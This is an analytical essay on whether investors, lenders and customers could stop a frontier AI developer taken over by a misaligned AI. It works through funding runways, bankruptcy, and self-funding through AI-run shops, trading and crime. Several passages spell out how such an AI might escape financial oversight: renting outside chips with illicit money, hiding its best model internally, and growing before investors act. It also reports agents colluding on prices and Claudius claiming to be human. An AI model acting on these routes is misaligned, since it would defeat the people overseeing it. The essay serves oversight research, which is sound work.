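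Anthropic's managers have tried to limit its dependence on outside capital. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand disappoints. As a result, a refusal by investors to provide more capital would take longer to harm the company.

OpenAI looks more exposed over the same period. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a July report that the company had more than $665 billion in chip and data-center commitments. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $180 billion on servers in 2029, four times its forecast for 2026. Without a payment schedule like Anthropic's, outsiders can't tell in which month OpenAI's bills would exceed its cash.

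### What happened when investors gave OpenAI less

OpenAI's autumn funding round was a partial test of what happens when investors refuse to provide capital. The company first sought $30 billion. By November 6 it had received about $11 billion, and Hindustan Times reported that the round might still reach $20 billion. The round ended at $15 billion.

Besides the fall in AI stocks and worries about infrastructure, investors had a reason for concern specific to OpenAI. In October the company put its revenue run rate at about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than investors had heard a month earlier, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*. Investors reacted within weeks to a number they understood, but a warning about an AI system's goals would be harder to express as a single number.

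OpenAI isn't known to have canceled a training run or a data center because of the smaller round. It had paused training earlier in the year, but that was because of its agents' behavior. CNA's forecast, published on December 1, after the round, described a surge in spending in the second half of the year. The missing $15 billion would have paid for four and a half months of 2027, and OpenAI can try again to raise it that year, when it plans to list its shares.

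The test is only partial because the investors who did pay supplied $15 billion, and OpenAI already had most of the money from a very large March round. If everyone had refused, the estimate above would have fallen from 17 months to under 13. That would probably have frightened its managers into making some cuts, but it wouldn't have stopped the company in 2026.

### Who would pay instead

OpenAI replaced some of the missing money while the round was still open. Hindustan Times reports that a group of backers from the United Arab Emirates joined, and that OpenAI was working with banks to raise more from wealthy individuals and small investors. A sovereign fund might invest where a pension fund wouldn't, because it may want influence or access to technology as well as a return. Small investors usually know less than the professionals who have just declined to invest.

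A listed company can get around a refusing investor even more easily, by selling new shares gradually on the exchange to buyers who never negotiate with management. Anthropic's undiluted valuation at its listing was $1.1 trillion. Issuing new stock equal to 2% of that would raise about $22 billion, or about $11 billion at half the share price.

Lenders can also replace investors who refuse, and they may not need much confidence in the AI company. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News reports that if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will pay the difference. Suppose $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $15 billion. Broadcom would pay $14 billion, reducing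 the lenders' loss from $25 billion to $11 billion.

Such guarantees could become much larger. Capacity reports that OpenAI has discussed a $250 billion guarantee from Nvidia for a data-center campus in Ohio. A lender who had heard something troubling about OpenAI could still reasonably lend because of Nvidia's guarantee.

A company could also be bought by a richer one, as xAI was by SpaceX, or get support from the government. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance its data centers, then withdrew the remark after criticism. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, responded that there would be no federal bailout, because other frontier companies would replace one that failed. But the US government had bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel three months earlier, and officials might support a bailout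 if they thought a company's collapse would give China the lead in AI.

The company can most easily replace an investor who withdraws alone over a private suspicion. A public alarm might frighten all investors at once, and the autumn round showed that their moods can change together. The supply of replacement money therefore depends a good deal on how public and convincing the evidence is. A sovereign fund that would readily replace a nervous bank might hesitate if the company's own safety staff had voiced their concerns on television.

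### Why investors rescue companies they regret funding

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms in socialist economies, where ministries kept loss-making factories open with subsidies, tax relief and easy credit. He said such firms had a soft budget constraint, meaning they could expect somebody to cover their losses. A firm has a hard constraint if it must close when it can't pay its bills. Kornai's main concern was that managers who expect a rescue become careless about costs and keep asking for more investment.

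In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed that private investors can have the same problem even when they care only about profit, because money already spent no longer affects which next step is most profitable.

For example, an investor might put $10 billion into a project that is expected to need nothing more. The project turns out to be slow and needs another $10 billion before it will return $15 billion. If the investor had known this at the start, it would have refused, because the project would cost $20 billion and return $15 billion. But once the first $10 billion is spent, paying another $10 billion to get $15 billion leaves the investor $5 billion better off than walking away, so it pays. Managers who foresee this have little reason to avoid slow projects or to admit that they have one.

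Dewatripont and Maskin then consider what happens if the first investor has no money left and a second must supply the rest. The first investor's supervision makes the project more valuable, but much of that value would now go to the second investor, so the first supervises less. If the project will then return only $9 billion, the second investor won't put in $10 billion, and the project ends. Dividing money among many investors therefore makes the threat to stop more believable, but in this model they may also close slow projects that deserved to continue.

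By this reasoning, Anthropic's listing should have hardened its budget constraint a little, since thousands of small shareholders can't easily organize a rescue. But its largest supporters are still a few very rich companies with large stakes to protect. If Amazon's $159 billion stake were about to become worthless, Amazon might do better to pay the remaining $15 billion it has promised, even if it never got that money back. It would gain as long as paying raised the chance of saving the stake by more than about 9 percentage points.

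Supplier guarantees give more parties a reason to keep an AI company from failing. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that these guarantees may make individual lenders safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system, according to UA.News. If Anthropic's failure would hurt Broadcom, Google and their lenders together, a government might rescue Anthropic even if it had no interest in AI.

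The theory explains why investors keep paying for a project that has disappointed them. A profitable compromised developer wouldn't need a rescue at all.

### Stability AI and Inflection

Investors have let AI companies run short of money. Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, raised about $101 million in 2022 and spent heavily on rented chips. In the first quarter of 2024 it reportedly had less than $5 million in revenue and lost more than $30 million, and it owed close to $100 million to cloud firms and other suppliers. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive that March.

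Stability survived. New investors, including the former Facebook president Sean Parker, put in about $80 million in June. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from some $300 million in future payments, a literal example of a soft budget constraint. Several of the researchers who created Stable Diffusion had already left, and they founded Black Forest Labs, which released a competing image model that August.

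Stability's shortage of money did not affect the models it had already released. The company had published Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with a suitable computer could keep running the model. The chips it used belonged to cloud firms, which could rent them to other customers.

Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, had raised about $1.5 billion and was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips with the cloud firm CoreWeave. It wasn't bankrupt in March 2024, but Pi earned little, and keeping up with OpenAI and Google would have taken far more capital. Microsoft, already an investor, hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its roughly 70 employees, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models. Inflection continued under a new chief executive, selling AI to companies.

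A lack of capital stopped Inflection from competing to build the most capable models and severely weakened Stability, which is evidence that investors have power. But in both cases the people and the models soon had new backers, and Inflection's was one of the richest companies in the world. If a compromised developer ended this way, its buyer might re-examine the models, or might copy them onto many more computers.

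The comparison is also limited because Inflection and Stability were much smaller. All the money Inflection ever raised would have covered about two weeks of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2027. No frontier company of OpenAI's or Anthropic's present size has run out of money. If one were running out, its suppliers and lenders would have much more to lose than Stability's did.

### What insolvency would do

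A company that can't pay its debts may keep operating. A large American company would probably file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which is designed to keep a business running while it renegotiates its debts. Its creditors generally can't seize its property without the court's permission, and its existing managers usually stay in charge. The company can borrow new money by promising the lender repayment ahead of older creditors.

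Some bankruptcy protections would help a compromised developer keep its compute. Courts often refuse to enforce a clause that ends a contract merely because the customer has gone bankrupt. The developer can also drop contracts it no longer wants, so it might shed its most expensive leases and keep the machines its AI needed most. It would still have to pay for what it used during the bankruptcy case, so a developer with no income couldn't continue for long.

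Bankruptcy gives outsiders a chance to take control of the company, which they may not have had before. If there has been fraud or gross mismanagement, the court can replace the managers with a trustee. When FTX collapsed in 2022, a new chief executive who had dealt with Enron's liquidation took over and soon reported a complete failure of controls. A trustee or new chief executive could order an AI company's systems switched off. However, a trustee's job is to recover money for creditors, and the models might be the most valuable thing to sell.

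### The next training run and the models already running

Refusing a company capital is more effective at preventing growth than at ending its existing operations. For example, a company with $50 billion that spends $10 billion a month and takes in $6 billion would run out of money in 12.5 months. If investors refused it more capital and it canceled its next large training run and the new data centers that go with it, its spending would fall to $7 billion a month and its losses to $1 billion. The refusal would have stopped the next model, but the company could keep running its present one for 50 months, four times as long as before.

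Investors who act late may be unable to stop even the next model. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, which means much of the capacity for next year's training is already under contract. Financial Express quotes the company as warning that training runs may take weeks or months, much shorter than the runways calculated above. A refusal today would mainly affect machines that arrive in 2028 or later.

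Refusing capital could affect short-notice purchases more quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, when demand exceeded its computing capacity, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices. A company that was saving its cash couldn't do this so easily, and neither could a misaligned AI at that company that suddenly needed more machines.

Lenders to the suppliers also have some influence over growth. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic has warned that some suppliers depend on outside finance to buy chips and build facilities, and that without it Anthropic's capacity could arrive late or not at all. A bank could therefore slow Anthropic down by refusing to lend to one of these suppliers. Epoch AI expects the lenders behind the $34.5 billion of chip debt to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. But they have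 already committed the money, so they probably couldn't stop unless the contract gave them grounds.

How much it would help to stop the next model depends on what the current one can do. If the AI directing a compromised developer still needed a more capable successor before it could act against people's wishes, blocking the next training run might be enough. If the AI could already do so, the developer's managers would help most by shutting it down, and investors can't force them to do that by withholding money.

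### How fast a takeover might happen

Refusal can work only if it takes effect before the AI can do without investors. Let D be the number of months between the company becoming compromised and investors refusing to pay, R the runway it has left at that point, and T the number of months the AI needs to become independent of outside money. The company runs out in time only if

D + R < T

OpenAI's estimated runway makes R about 17 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence by about the end of that year. If we take those nine months as T, investors would be too late even if they refused on the first day. Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of AI workers also suggests that refusing capital would not stop the company in time.

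Investors would have more time to act if people lost control to AI gradually. *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes this happening as AI systems take over more of the economy, which could take many years. If it took five years, investors could take up to 43 months to notice and refuse funding, and a company like OpenAI would still run out of money before the process ended, provided nobody replaced those investors and the company didn't cut its spending to make the money last longer.

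The best reason to think that refusal could work faster than this arithmetic suggests is that honest managers would respond well before the last month. A chief executive who sees that no one will join the next funding round may ask why, and might pause the company's AI to win investors back. But managers at a compromised developer might no longer be able to find out what is wrong or make the AI stop.

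Investors are in a worse position with Anthropic. The company has $249.3 billion in cash and its business recently covered its own operating costs, so R might be several years or have no limit. Before the listing, Anthropic raised money in February and May 2026, so an investor with doubts could expect another chance to refuse within months. That investor may now have to wait years for the company to seek more capital.

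### Funding that stops after a safety incident

Investors could shorten R by paying in instalments. If OpenAI's $15 billion had arrived in 12 equal monthly payments, investors who became alarmed after the third could have withheld the remaining $11.25 billion. Instead, they paid in a few large transfers and have nothing left to withhold. But monthly payments would have had little effect on their own, since OpenAI would still have had around $42 billion from other sources, by the estimate above.

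Loans already include penalties triggered by specific events. Under terms reported by UA.News, Anthropic can give Broadcom notes in place of rent. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest on those notes rises from 9% to 13%, and Broadcom can convert them into stock at 85% of the market price. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $400 million a year, and converting them would give Broadcom stock worth about $11.8 billion. A contract could just as easily impose the same penalties after a serious safety incident, but no frontier AI company has publicly agreed to such a term.

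Environmental finance offers a precedent for tying a company's interest rate to its conduct. The Italian energy company Enel issued bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed a target for cutting its emissions. It missed its 2023 target and had to pay the higher rate. But a quarter of a point on $30 billion of debt is $75 million a year, which is less than one day of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2027.

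A stronger loan term would block further borrowing after an incident until an independent evaluator had reported on the incident. This would suit the staged chip debt, a $34.5 billion loan in sixteen stages that average about $2.2 billion each. Lenders could withhold the money for one delivery of equipment at a time without ruining the company. Anthropic could pay for the equipment itself, since the whole loan is only about 14% of its cash, but a company with less money would have to wait.

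The harshest loan term would treat a serious incident as a default and make the entire loan due at once. Lenders could then bankrupt the company, but for the reasons Dewatripont and Maskin give, they would often waive the default in exchange for a higher interest rate. The threat would be more believable if someone with no money in the company decided whether to waive the default.

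## Whether an AI-run company could pay its own way

Penalties in a loan or an investment contract matter only to a company that needs to borrow or raise money. How close a company is to doing without either depends on which costs its revenue has to cover:

1. Current operations. Revenue covers the cost of running the company as it is today, including the compute it already uses.
2. The next generation. After paying for everything except compute, the company has enough revenue left to meet the bills for its next training runs and data centers as they fall due.
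3. Growth with no outside money. The company also pays up front for the chips and buildings that suppliers and their lenders would otherwise finance.

A company whose revenue covers its current operations can survive if investors refuse to fund it, though it may have to stop growing. If its revenue also covers the development of its next generation of models, investors can't stop it from building more capable ones, but a bank still might by refusing to lend to its suppliers. Investors and banks lose all of this power only if the company can grow without outside money, including loans to its suppliers.

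### Covering current operations

Anthropic's revenue roughly covers its current operating costs, while OpenAI's falls far short. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's revenue at $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* gives an operating loss of $693 million for the first half. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so it must have had an operating loss of about $1.67 billion in the first.

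| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73bn | −$1.67bn | – | – |
| Second | $11.56bn | +$0.97bn | about $6.7bn | −$10.1bn |
| Third | $16.96bn | −$0.57bn | $10bn | −$10.9bn |

Over the nine months, Anthropic lost about $1.26 billion on $33.25 billion of revenue, or less than 4 cents for each dollar of revenue. A company that close to breaking even can go from profit to loss just by buying more compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic's spending on compute grew by $5 billion, almost as much as the $5.4 billion growth in its revenue.

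Anthropic did better in cash terms than its operating loss suggests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* gives an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half. Adjusted figures usually leave out stock pay, which uses no cash. thezvi puts cash flow for the same period at $3.9 billion.

Some of that cash came indirectly from investors. Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its savings in those six months, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). If the $3.9 billion is operating cash flow, which normally includes interest, over a quarter of it was interest on money that investors had supplied. Anthropic's cash flow would have been positive without the interest, but it also depends on staff accepting stock as part of their pay, which they do because investors will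 buy it from them.

OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. In the third quarter, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Its revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the two quarters and its costs by about $4.1 billion, so its loss grew even though its margin improved.

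If OpenAI had frozen its costs at the third-quarter level, revenue growth of 50% a quarter would have brought it into profit within two quarters. But much of its spending is meant to produce that growth. It has also been cutting prices to win customers from Anthropic and told investors it might cut them further, The Paypers reports.

### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Most of the loss was an accounting charge on its convertible notes.

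Suppose a company borrows $1 billion with a note that the lender can swap for 10 million shares, and the shares are worth $100 each. If the share price rises to $300, the note is worth $3 billion to the lender. If the company records the note as a debt at its current value, it has to report a $2 billion loss, although no cash has left the company. When the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears and the company never pays the $3 billion. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they now own a smaller part of the company.

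Anthropic's charges of this kind came to $72.4 billion. The operating loss was another $0.7 billion, which leaves about $7.6 billion in other charges. Muppidi and Hirsch describe the $72.4 billion as a one-time charge, but a similar one followed in the third quarter. Financial Express reports that changes in the value of the notes made up $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104.0 billion loss over nine months.

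The same accounting would produce a paper profit if Anthropic's value fell while the notes were outstanding. Net profit is therefore a poor measure of whether the company could manage without investors, because it would mostly reflect changes in the share price, in reverse.

### OpenAI's two run rates

OpenAI's reported run rate for September 2026 dropped from about $70 billion to about $50 billion, but the drop did not reflect lower sales. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times, attributes it to investors' efforts to compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

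OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud firms differently, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* explains. If a customer spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, OpenAI counts only its $20 share. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud firm, Anthropic counts the whole $100 and records the cloud firm's share as a sales cost.

Investors raised OpenAI's figure to match Anthropic's method and got about $40 billion for August. They then heard that OpenAI's revenue had grown by about 70% and applied that growth to the $40 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*. This gave them $68 billion, or roughly $70 billion. OpenAI's projection of a $70 billion run rate for the end of 2026, reported by The Paypers, may have added to the confusion.

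The $50 billion figure fits OpenAI's results much better. A $70 billion run rate would mean revenue of about $5.8 billion in September, leaving only $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August together. OpenAI would have earned less per month in those two months than in the spring, even though by all accounts it was growing.

Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion on October 31, up $10 billion in a month. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* warns against comparing Anthropic's revenue directly with OpenAI's. But the difference in how they count revenue hardly matters for self-financing. If a cloud firm keeps $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic has $80 to spend whether it reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost or $80 of revenue.

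### Covering the next generation

Anthropic's $81 billion run rate would not pay for the compute it has ordered. We can estimate the shortfall from its first-half results. It took in $16.3 billion, spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, and had $1.6 billion left on the adjusted measure. Everything else therefore cost about $5.8 billion, or 36 cents of each dollar of revenue, which leaves 64 cents for compute.

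At that rate, $81 billion of revenue leaves about $52 billion a year for compute, but Anthropic has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027. It would need about $110 billion of revenue over those 12 months to cover this without drawing on its savings. That is 36% above the October run rate, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone.

The later payments are harder to cover. They average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, which would require annual revenue of about $183 billion. IBTimes UK counts only fixed or guaranteed minimum payments and gives a lower total of $265.6 billion through June 2030. Spread over four years, those payments would require annual revenue of about $104 billion. Both estimates assume that Anthropic's other costs rise in proportion to its revenue and that it buys no compute beyond what it has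 already committed to.

Anthropic can't yet pay for its next generation out of revenue, but it could soon if it keeps growing at even a fraction of its recent pace. If its growth stalled, it would have to draw on its savings and eventually go back to investors. OpenAI can't pay for its next generation either, since its revenue doesn't cover its current one.

Replacing the staff with AI would save little compared with what the company spends on compute. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi. Even if each cost $1 million a year in cash, replacing them all would save $5.3 billion a year, less than the average monthly compute payment in the coming year. An AI-run company would save more by making its models cheaper to train and run.

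### Growing with no outside money

A company that refuses all outside money can grow only as fast as its profits allow. Let m be the profit on each dollar of revenue, and k the amount the company must spend on chips and buildings to earn one more dollar a year. The fastest it can grow is then

g = m ÷ k

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, thezvi reports, citing Bloomberg. If each extra dollar of annual revenue required $2 of equipment (an illustrative figure), Anthropic could grow by 5.5% a year using only its profits. Doubling in a year would require $2 of profit on each dollar of revenue, which is impossible.

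Much better technology would change this. If AI research cut k to 50 cents and raised the margin to 50%, the company could double every year without outside funding. A compromised developer would have thousands or millions of AI researchers available to work on those improvements. Until they succeeded, it would have to grow slowly, spend its savings or let somebody else pay for the data centers.

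Google and Meta have come closest to funding their own growth. According to their annual results, Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion in cash in 2025, and its capital spending was about $91 billion. Meta's operations generated about $116 billion, and its capital spending was about $72 billion. Even these two have less to spare now, and big cloud companies have been raising outside money for their plans.

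Investors have objected to this kind of spending without stopping it. In October 2025, Meta's stock fell 11% in a day after Mark Zuckerberg said the company would spend up to $72 billion that year. Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter Will Make You Choke* reports that shareholders lost more than $200 billion. Meta lost no cash when its stock fell, and it spent about as much as it had planned.

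An AI division inside such a company still depends for money on the parent's chief executive, who can cut its budget the same day, without waiting for a funding round, and can walk into the building and ask questions. This may be a better check than investors provide, as long as the chief executive doesn't rely on the division's AI to run the rest of the company.

### DeepSeek's turn to investors

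DeepSeek didn't need outside investors while its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In 2026 he sought outside capital for the first time. Techzine's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek is set to raise 6 billion euros* calls this a U-turn and adds that DeepSeek's V4 model had been less competitive than R1 was in early 2025. Most likely, High-Flyer could no longer cover the cost of keeping up with rivals.

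DeepSeek's first funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. Its founder, Liang, supplied about 20 billion yuan, making him the largest investor. The others had to put their money into a partnership he manages. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Liang had already told them he cared more about basic research and artificial general intelligence than about short-term profit.

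China's state-backed AI fund got better terms, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. It invested directly, has voting rights and can sell when it likes, though the article notes that Reuters could not verify the details.

A larger round followed within months, which trend's *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung* put at $12 billion. In November, registration records showed investors including Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

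DeepSeek's experience somewhat supports the view that frontier companies need investors, since even a company known for building good models cheaply ended up seeking billions of dollars. But a company may not have to give investors much in return. Most of DeepSeek's first outside investors have no vote and no way to exit their investment, so they can only withhold further money. If any investor could restrain DeepSeek, it would probably be the Chinese government.

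### Businesses that AI systems run

High-Flyer's money came from a business that people ran. A misaligned AI that wanted to escape its company's investors might try to earn money itself, and several experiments have tested how well AI systems run a business.

The best-known test is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

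For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. They also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was among the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

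Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes messaged each other through the night about "eternal transcendence". They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 law banned such contracts. Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of human support, and people made the deliveries and stocked the shelves.

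Andon Labs later opened a real shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna orders the stock, sets the prices and plans the shifts of its human employees.

After about five months, the shop had taken in around $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Andon Labs' bill for the AI, Luna, was also about $20,000, so the sales would have paid for only that. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, while etailment's figures imply a loss of just under $40,000. The two losses would roughly agree if the smaller one leaves out the AI bill.

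Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It also approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. But according to etailment, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. Anthropic likewise suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful. A misaligned AI might not have this weakness, so these experiments could underestimate what it would earn.

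Simulations allow a fairer comparison between models. In Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and even the top models make only a small fraction of that.

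In a version where three models competed on the same street, Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Competition probably held their profits down, so the $11,182 isn't directly comparable with the $63,000.

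A frontier company's bills are far larger than a shop like Luna's could pay. Luna's shop takes in about $4,000 a month, while Anthropic's bill from SpaceXAI is $3.1 billion a month. It would take about 775,000 such shops to pay that bill, even if they had no costs of their own.

### Trading

Eight leading AI models mostly lost money trading US technology stocks in Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, though trading looks like a more promising business for an AI because it needs no shelves or staff. In each of four competitions with different rules, every model got $10,000 to trade for two weeks. Together they lost about a third of their money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. If profit and loss were equally likely, we would expect 16 profitable results, but the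 models were trading the same stocks in the same weeks, so their results weren't independent.

The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests and found at least one profitable model in each. This is weak evidence of skill, because if eight models each had an even chance of making a profit, at least one would do so more than 99% of the time. The middle-ranked model made money in only two of the contests.

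Larger tests have also had poor results. *AI-Trader* (2025) put six models into live markets for US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, where they had to find their own information. Most had poor returns and managed risk badly. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' money in obscure cryptocurrencies for 21 days, and a later group that traded mostly with pretend money. Neither group showed any ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall.

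AI systems are getting better at related tasks such as forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI forecasters trailed a team of ten professionals by 0.26 points a question, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had trailed by about 20 points.

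But a trader has to beat the market price, which already reflects the views of many good forecasters. A trader using an AI model that anyone can rent is unlikely to do that for long, because competitors can rent it too. A compromised developer might have a better model than anyone else, and these tests can't measure how much it would earn.

The records of the best human-run trading firms suggest a rough limit on what an AI could earn by trading. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, the firm's Medallion fund made more than $100 billion in trading profits over about 30 years. That averages a little over $3 billion a year, which would cover about one month of SpaceXAI's bill. Jane Street's net trading revenue of $20.5 billion in 2024 would have covered between six and seven months. An AI that matched Jane Street would bring in a lot of money,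 but Jane Street and its rivals would notice the profits it had to take from them.

### Illicit income

In 2024, METR analyzed what it called rogue replication, in which an AI copies itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control and pays for them partly through crimes such as online fraud. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of such copies. The AI in that analysis could start with a few rented machines and add more as money came in, but a compromised developer that wanted to keep its data centers would owe billions of dollars in the first month.

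Crime would be a poor way to pay such a bill. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, or about $1.4 billion a month. An AI that took all of it would have covered less than half of what Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI. The total is larger, because many victims never report their losses and many live outside the United States. But banks and police would investigate theft on anything near that scale, and a company that spent the money would have to explain to its auditors where it came from.

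Smaller sums could still matter if a misaligned AI tried to set up a safe place to run outside the company. At $2 an hour per chip, $100 million would rent about 5,700 chips for a year, and the company's investors could not cut off access to them.

### Selling the best models or keeping them

A compromised developer would earn far more by selling its models than by trading or stealing. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending, or about $2.4 billion, went to serving customers. This brought in $16.3 billion, nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of compute. A misaligned AI seeking as much compute as possible in two years would therefore have reason to keep the company serving customers.

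As a company becomes able to pay its own way through sales, however, it depends more on its customers. They gain some of the power that investors lose, and they can act faster. Financial Express reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch note that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. If the top five left, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion a month at its October run rate, starting almost at once.

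Customers have shown that they will use their power to leave when a product disappoints them. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a temporary drop in the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, wants to use less of Claude as it develops its own AI, Khaleej Times reports. A misaligned model that did excellent work would give customers no such commercial reason to leave, and they would see even less of what went on inside the company than its investors do.

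Customers might still be the first to notice if the AI behaved oddly in only one conversation in ten million. More than 11,900 of them each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, and they use Claude for tasks that its developers never thought to test.

A company can avoid this scrutiny by keeping its best model to itself. Ajeya Cotra, whose work Karnofsky used for his estimate of the AI workforce, discusses this in a 2026 essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, but she argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, even that short a lead could become a very large difference in capability. The leader could then keep its most advanced system internal and use it to develop weapons that would threaten even the US military. She worries about this even if the AI does exactly what the company wants.

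A company that kept its best model internal would lose a lot of revenue if its rivals were close behind, because customers would move to whoever sold something better, as some did in the third quarter. Khaleej Times cites a Capgemini study in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download, because AI was costing more than they had budgeted.

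A company with a big lead could make money without selling its best model. A model one generation behind could still be the best product on the market, and selling it would bring in revenue while the newest model did research that no customer ever saw. This would be close to ideal for a compromised developer, and outsiders would see an ordinary, successful business that was a little slow to release its products.

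Cotra proposes that the law require AI companies to sell any model they use internally. Outsiders could then test the same model that was doing the company's research. The rule would also bring in more revenue, making the company less dependent on investors. If the model were misaligned, copies of it would be working in thousands of other companies. Cotra adds that a third party would have to verify compliance, because customers can't tell whether the model on sale is the company's best.
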